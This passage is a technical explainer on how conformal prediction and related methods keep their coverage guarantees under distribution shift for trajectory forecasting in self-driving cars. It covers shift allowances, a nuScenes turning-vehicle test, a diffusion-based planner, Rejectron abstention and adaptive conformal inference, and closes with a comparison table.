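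A developer can avoid the estimation problem by using weather, light and road type as the inputs. The ratio for each combination of these, or cell, is its share of cases in deployment divided by its share of the calibration data. Before launching in a city, the developer can measure the new shares from unlabelled drives and see which cells would have unbounded prediction sets. However, the guarantee holds only on average over the new mix of cells, so it is weaker than a guarantee for each cell.

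### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Another approach leaves the cause of the shift open and limits its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If the nonconformity scores under $P$ and $Q$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart by this measure, then for any fixed threshold $q$

$$Q(\text{score} \le q) \;\ge\; P(\text{score} \le q) - \varepsilon.$$

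The prediction set contains the truth exactly when the score is at most $q$, so coverage falls by at most $\varepsilon$. If the shift is 5 percentage points, a predictor calibrated for 90% coverage stays at or above 85%, and a developer who expects such a shift can keep coverage at or above 90% by calibrating for 95%.

This guarantee doesn't require covariate shift, so people may respond differently to the same traffic situation as long as the distribution of errors changes little. A new city with unfamiliar buildings doesn't weaken the guarantee if the errors stay the same. But the developer has to calibrate for a coverage of $1-\alpha+\varepsilon$, which must stay below 100%. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the shift $\varepsilon$ must therefore be smaller than 0.1%, and rain alone could easily cause a larger one.

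An $f$-divergence measures the shift through the ratio of the two densities. The function $f$ sets the penalty for a ratio far from 1, and different choices give total variation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and other measures. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give a formula adapted from Cauchois and colleagues. If coverage is $u$ before a shift of size at most $r$, the lowest possible coverage afterwards is the smallest $v$ for which

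$$u\, f(v/u) \;+\; (1-u)\, f\bigl((1-v)/(1-u)\bigr) \;\le\; r.$$

For total variation, the worst-case coverage is $u - r$, as before. For KL divergence, $f(t) = t \ln t$, and a shift of 0.05 can lower 90% coverage to about 79%. Calibrating for 96.9% coverage would restore the 90%. The required level always stays below 100% under KL divergence, but the divergence becomes infinite if the new conditions produce errors of a size that was impossible in the old ones.

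Wasserstein distances measure how far the scores move, so for forecasts they can be in metres. The strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is at most $\eta$ if one can pair the old scores with the new ones so that no score moves by more than $\eta$. Adding $\eta$ to the threshold then restores the guarantee.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines both ideas. A share $\rho$ of the scores may change by any amount, and the rest may move by at most $\eta$. Apart from a correction for the size of the calibration set, the threshold becomes

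$$(1-\alpha+\rho)\text{-quantile of the calibration scores} \;+\; \eta.$$

The developer chooses the radius ($\varepsilon$, $r$, $\eta$ or $\rho$), and the original calibration data contain no information about what it should be. The developer can base it on experience with earlier changes or on a few labelled drives in the new conditions. If there are many such drives, calibrating on them directly is simpler. *A Unified Perspective* leaves open how to estimate the radius from data and include the estimation error in the guarantee.

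### Turning cars on nuScenes

The same paper, from August 2026, tests these repairs on recorded driving. It calibrates the simple forecaster on 1,000 vehicles that drove straight and tests it on vehicles that turned. The score is the distance between the predicted and true positions after six seconds, so each prediction set is a circle around the predicted position. The target is 90% coverage with 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. The table shows averages over 1,000 repetitions.

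| Allowance for shift | Coverage on turns | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| 8 m added | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| 5 m added, 5% of cases free to change, average guarantee | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| The same allowance, two-level guarantee | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

Two variants use a fixed number of metres instead of the usual correction for sampling. They reached 92.3% and 94.1%, with radii of 31.5 and 33.1 metres.

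Without a repair, the circles missed a third of the turning vehicles, more than three times the tolerated rate. The repairs restored coverage but multiplied the circles' area by 2.2 to 3.3. A planner could hardly use a circle with a radius of 30 metres, which spans an entire junction. Much of that size is due to the forecaster, which can't predict a turn.

The allowance of 8 metres was too small to satisfy the theorem, which requires that no percentile of the errors move by more than the allowance. The 90th percentile moved by 9.5 metres, from 20.2 metres for straight driving to 29.7 metres for turns. Coverage still met its target because the two-level correction for sampling had added nearly 3 metres. The good result in that row therefore doesn't confirm the guarantee, though it shows that a rough allowance can work.

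Choosing the allowance is harder. In the paper's parallel test with disturbed ImageNet photographs, the allowance was set to bring average coverage to 90% at the mildest level of disturbance, which requires labelled photographs from the shifted conditions. With that allowance, the most robust conformal method kept its two-level guarantee at the two mildest of the five disturbance levels, but the allowance was too small at the higher levels.

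With labelled examples of turns, a developer could instead calibrate a separate radius for turning vehicles. It would be about 29.7 metres, close to the smallest of the repaired radii, and vehicles that drive straight would keep a radius of about 20 metres. The car usually can't determine in advance whether another vehicle will turn, but it can identify when it is approaching a junction, so the developer could use junctions as a cell. Where such labels exist, measuring the shift enlarges the prediction sets less than guarding against the worst shift within an allowance.

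### A planner with shift-robust regions

Rahaman and colleagues, in their paper of February 2026, try to keep the allowance small by first predicting how the errors will change. They assume that the behaviour of other road users depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. Their planner works as follows:

1. A diffusion model, a network that generates new data by gradually removing noise, learns from recorded drives how the distribution of forecasting errors depends on the observed quantity.
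2. During a drive, the car measures that quantity over a short period, and the model generates synthetic errors for the current value.
3. Conformal prediction uses these errors as calibration scores, with one score for the whole drive, and adds an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors.
4. The planner keeps the car clear of the resulting regions and replans at every step.

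The allowance now has to cover only the model's mistakes instead of the entire shift. If the model predicts a large shift well, the regions can stay fairly small.

The test used ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid one another, rather than road data. A car drove along a two-lane corridor with two other road users, whose destinations moved further sideways across ten environments. The observed quantity was the road users' average sideways speed. Rahaman and colleagues trained the diffusion model on five environments and tested the planner on all ten, with a coverage target of 90%.

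They compared four versions. One used calibration data from a single environment, like the planner of Lindemann and colleagues. Another used synthetic errors without an allowance. The other two added an allowance. One estimated it from test data, and the other derived it from a bound on the diffusion model's error.

When the car planned its whole trip at the start, the version with fixed calibration data often violated the safety distance. The version with synthetic errors alone also had violations, so matching the environment was not enough to prevent them. Both versions with an allowance kept coverage at its target and had almost no violations in any of the ten environments. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen, so a low collision rate is not evidence of valid coverage.

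Rahaman and colleagues plot the coverage of each version but do not tabulate it. They describe the regions as not overly conservative but do not report their sizes, so it is difficult to judge how much freedom to move the car lost.

The derived allowance also seems to have a gap. The planner treats the bound as a limit on the largest displacement, but it limits only the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a root-mean-square displacement. With a root-mean-square displacement of 0.1 metres, up to 4% of the errors could move by more than 0.5 metres. The Lévy–Prokhorov version could repair this by adding 0.5 metres and leaving 4% of cases free to change.

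Speed is another concern. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed under half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors. Each simulation step is an eighth of a second, so half a second is four steps. The method also assumes that a feasible plan exists at every step, and it doesn't yet cover people who react to the car or conditions that change during a drive.

A developer who declares a region in advance could use the observed quantity as an attribute, for example by declaring the range of traffic densities for which the model has matched real data. For a density without data, Rahaman and colleagues estimate the allowance from the nearest densities with data. This is reasonable between known densities but risky beyond them.

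### Abstaining on unfamiliar test data

All the guarantees above assume limits on how conditions can change. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) gives a guarantee for arbitrary new inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary. Its method must be allowed to abstain, and it needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions.

For example, suppose a sensor works above some unknown brightness limit and fails below it. In the labelled data, it always failed below 0.3 and always worked above 0.4, with no examples in between. Every limit between 0.3 and 0.4 fits the data, and the choice of limit affects predictions only in that gap. A system that abstains there makes no errors elsewhere, whatever mix of brightness levels it encounters.

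Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any class of classifiers:

1. It chooses a classifier $h$ from the class that makes no errors on the labelled data.
2. It looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on the labelled data but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled inputs.
3. If it finds one, the system abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search continues on the remaining inputs.
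4. It stops when no classifier in the class disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all the unlabelled inputs among those it still accepts.

The proof assumes that the true rule is itself in the class. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the labelled data, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, the search would have found the true rule and the system would abstain on those inputs. The system also rarely abstains on new inputs from the old conditions, because every classifier that the search finds agrees with $h$ on the labelled ones. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled inputs, and a class of VC dimension $d$, both rates are at most about

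$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a simple class with $d = 10$, 100,000 labelled inputs would bring both rates to roughly 1%.

The bound on abstention applies only to the old conditions. In the new ones, the system may abstain on every input, and it probably should if the inputs are entirely unfamiliar. If the old and new input distributions are $\varepsilon'$ apart in total variation, the abstention rate can rise by at most $\varepsilon'$.

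The error rate is also measured over all inputs, not just the accepted ones. If the system accepts a tenth of the inputs and answers 1% of all inputs wrongly, its selective risk is 10%.

The inputs can shift arbitrarily, but the rule that links them to labels must stay the same. If pedestrians begin to step out in front of robotaxis more often, this change can't be detected from unlabelled images. The chosen class of classifiers must also contain this rule. When no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee weakens with the square root of the best achievable error, so an error of 1% can lead to rates of 10% or more.

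Neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions, which would require tens of billions of labelled images for a 1% bound. Searching for a disagreeing network is also a hard optimisation problem that developers could solve only approximately, so they might miss disagreement. The experiments used handwritten letters, and the theory has no direct support from driving data.

A developer could still apply the idea before starting service in a new city, by collecting unlabelled drives there and training several networks to match the old labels but give different predictions on the new drives. The developer could then exclude or label the streets where the predictions differ. Certifying the remaining streets would require labelled cases.

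### Correcting the margins during the drive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success.

Let $\alpha$ be the tolerated miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method uses to set the threshold for forecast $t$. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the prediction set misses and 0 otherwise. The update is

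$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses.

If $\alpha_t$ falls to 0 or below, the method returns every possible position. That set can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ reaches 1 or more, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives

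$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - m_t) = \frac{\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1}{\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is between 0 and 1, the numerator on the right is at most $1+\gamma$ in size. Dividing by $T$ then yields

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, the miss rate is within one percentage point of the target after 10,100 forecasts, or about 17 minutes at ten forecasts a second. The derivation uses no probability, so the bound holds for every possible sequence of events. It would hold even if the forecaster produced random positions, so it guarantees little about the forecast at any single moment.

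The bound permits a run of misses on one dangerous stretch. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 at the start of the stretch, up to 12 forecasts in a row can miss before the set becomes unbounded. After 400 successes in a row on a quiet road, $\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.5 and the margins have narrowed. If the car then reaches a busy crossing, up to 56 forecasts in a row can miss. At ten forecasts a second and 50 km/h, the car covers nearly 80 metres in that time. The long-run miss rate is still 10%, because the successes on the quiet road offset the misses at the crossing.

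A larger step size shortens the run of misses. With $\gamma = 0.05$, at most three forecasts in a row can miss from a starting value of 0.1. But the margins then change abruptly, and after a few misses the planner gets an unbounded set and has to use its fallback.

This method suits forecasts because the car can check each one against what happened within seconds. But if the car looks three seconds ahead and makes ten forecasts a second, it makes 30 more forecasts before it learns that one has missed, so a run of misses that starts with $\alpha_t$ at 0.1 can grow from 12 to 42. Counting all 42 misses then pushes $\alpha_t$ far below zero, and the sets stay unbounded for about half a minute, until enough successes have raised it again.

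Detections don't come with labels, so when a detector misses a pedestrian, the car has no record of the miss and can't make the update. It may identify some misses later, for example if it detects a person at 20 metres who must have been visible at 60. It would still record no error for people it never detects.

Several motion planners use adaptive conformal prediction. Rahaman and colleagues object that its guarantee is only an average over time and doesn't ensure safety at each moment, which is why they chose robust regions. A developer also can't use the guarantee to certify a region before driving, because the bound doesn't distinguish one place from another. The method is more useful for monitoring within a region that other evidence supports. If $\alpha_t$ stays near zero, the forecasts miss more often than expected from the calibration data, and the car should slow down or leave.

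### Comparison

The table compares the five guarantees.

| Guarantee | What has to hold | What it bounds | Use for a region declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for each cell | Each cell's failure rate stays the same | The failure rate of any mix, by the worst cell's bound | Direct, if every cell has enough labelled data |
| Weighted conformal prediction | The same input leads to the same outcomes, and the density ratio is known | Average coverage in the new mix | Unlabelled drives show where sets become unbounded; those conditions stay outside |
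| Conformal prediction with an allowance for shift | The shift in scores is within a radius that the developer chooses | Coverage under every shift within the radius | Possible, if separate evidence supports the radius |
| Abstention with unlabelled test data | The labelling rule stays the same and is in a simple class | Errors on the new inputs, and abstention on the old ones | Suggests places to exclude or label; impractical as a proof for neural networks |
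| Adaptive conformal inference | The truth becomes known soon after each prediction | The average miss rate over a long drive | None before driving; can trigger the fallback during it |
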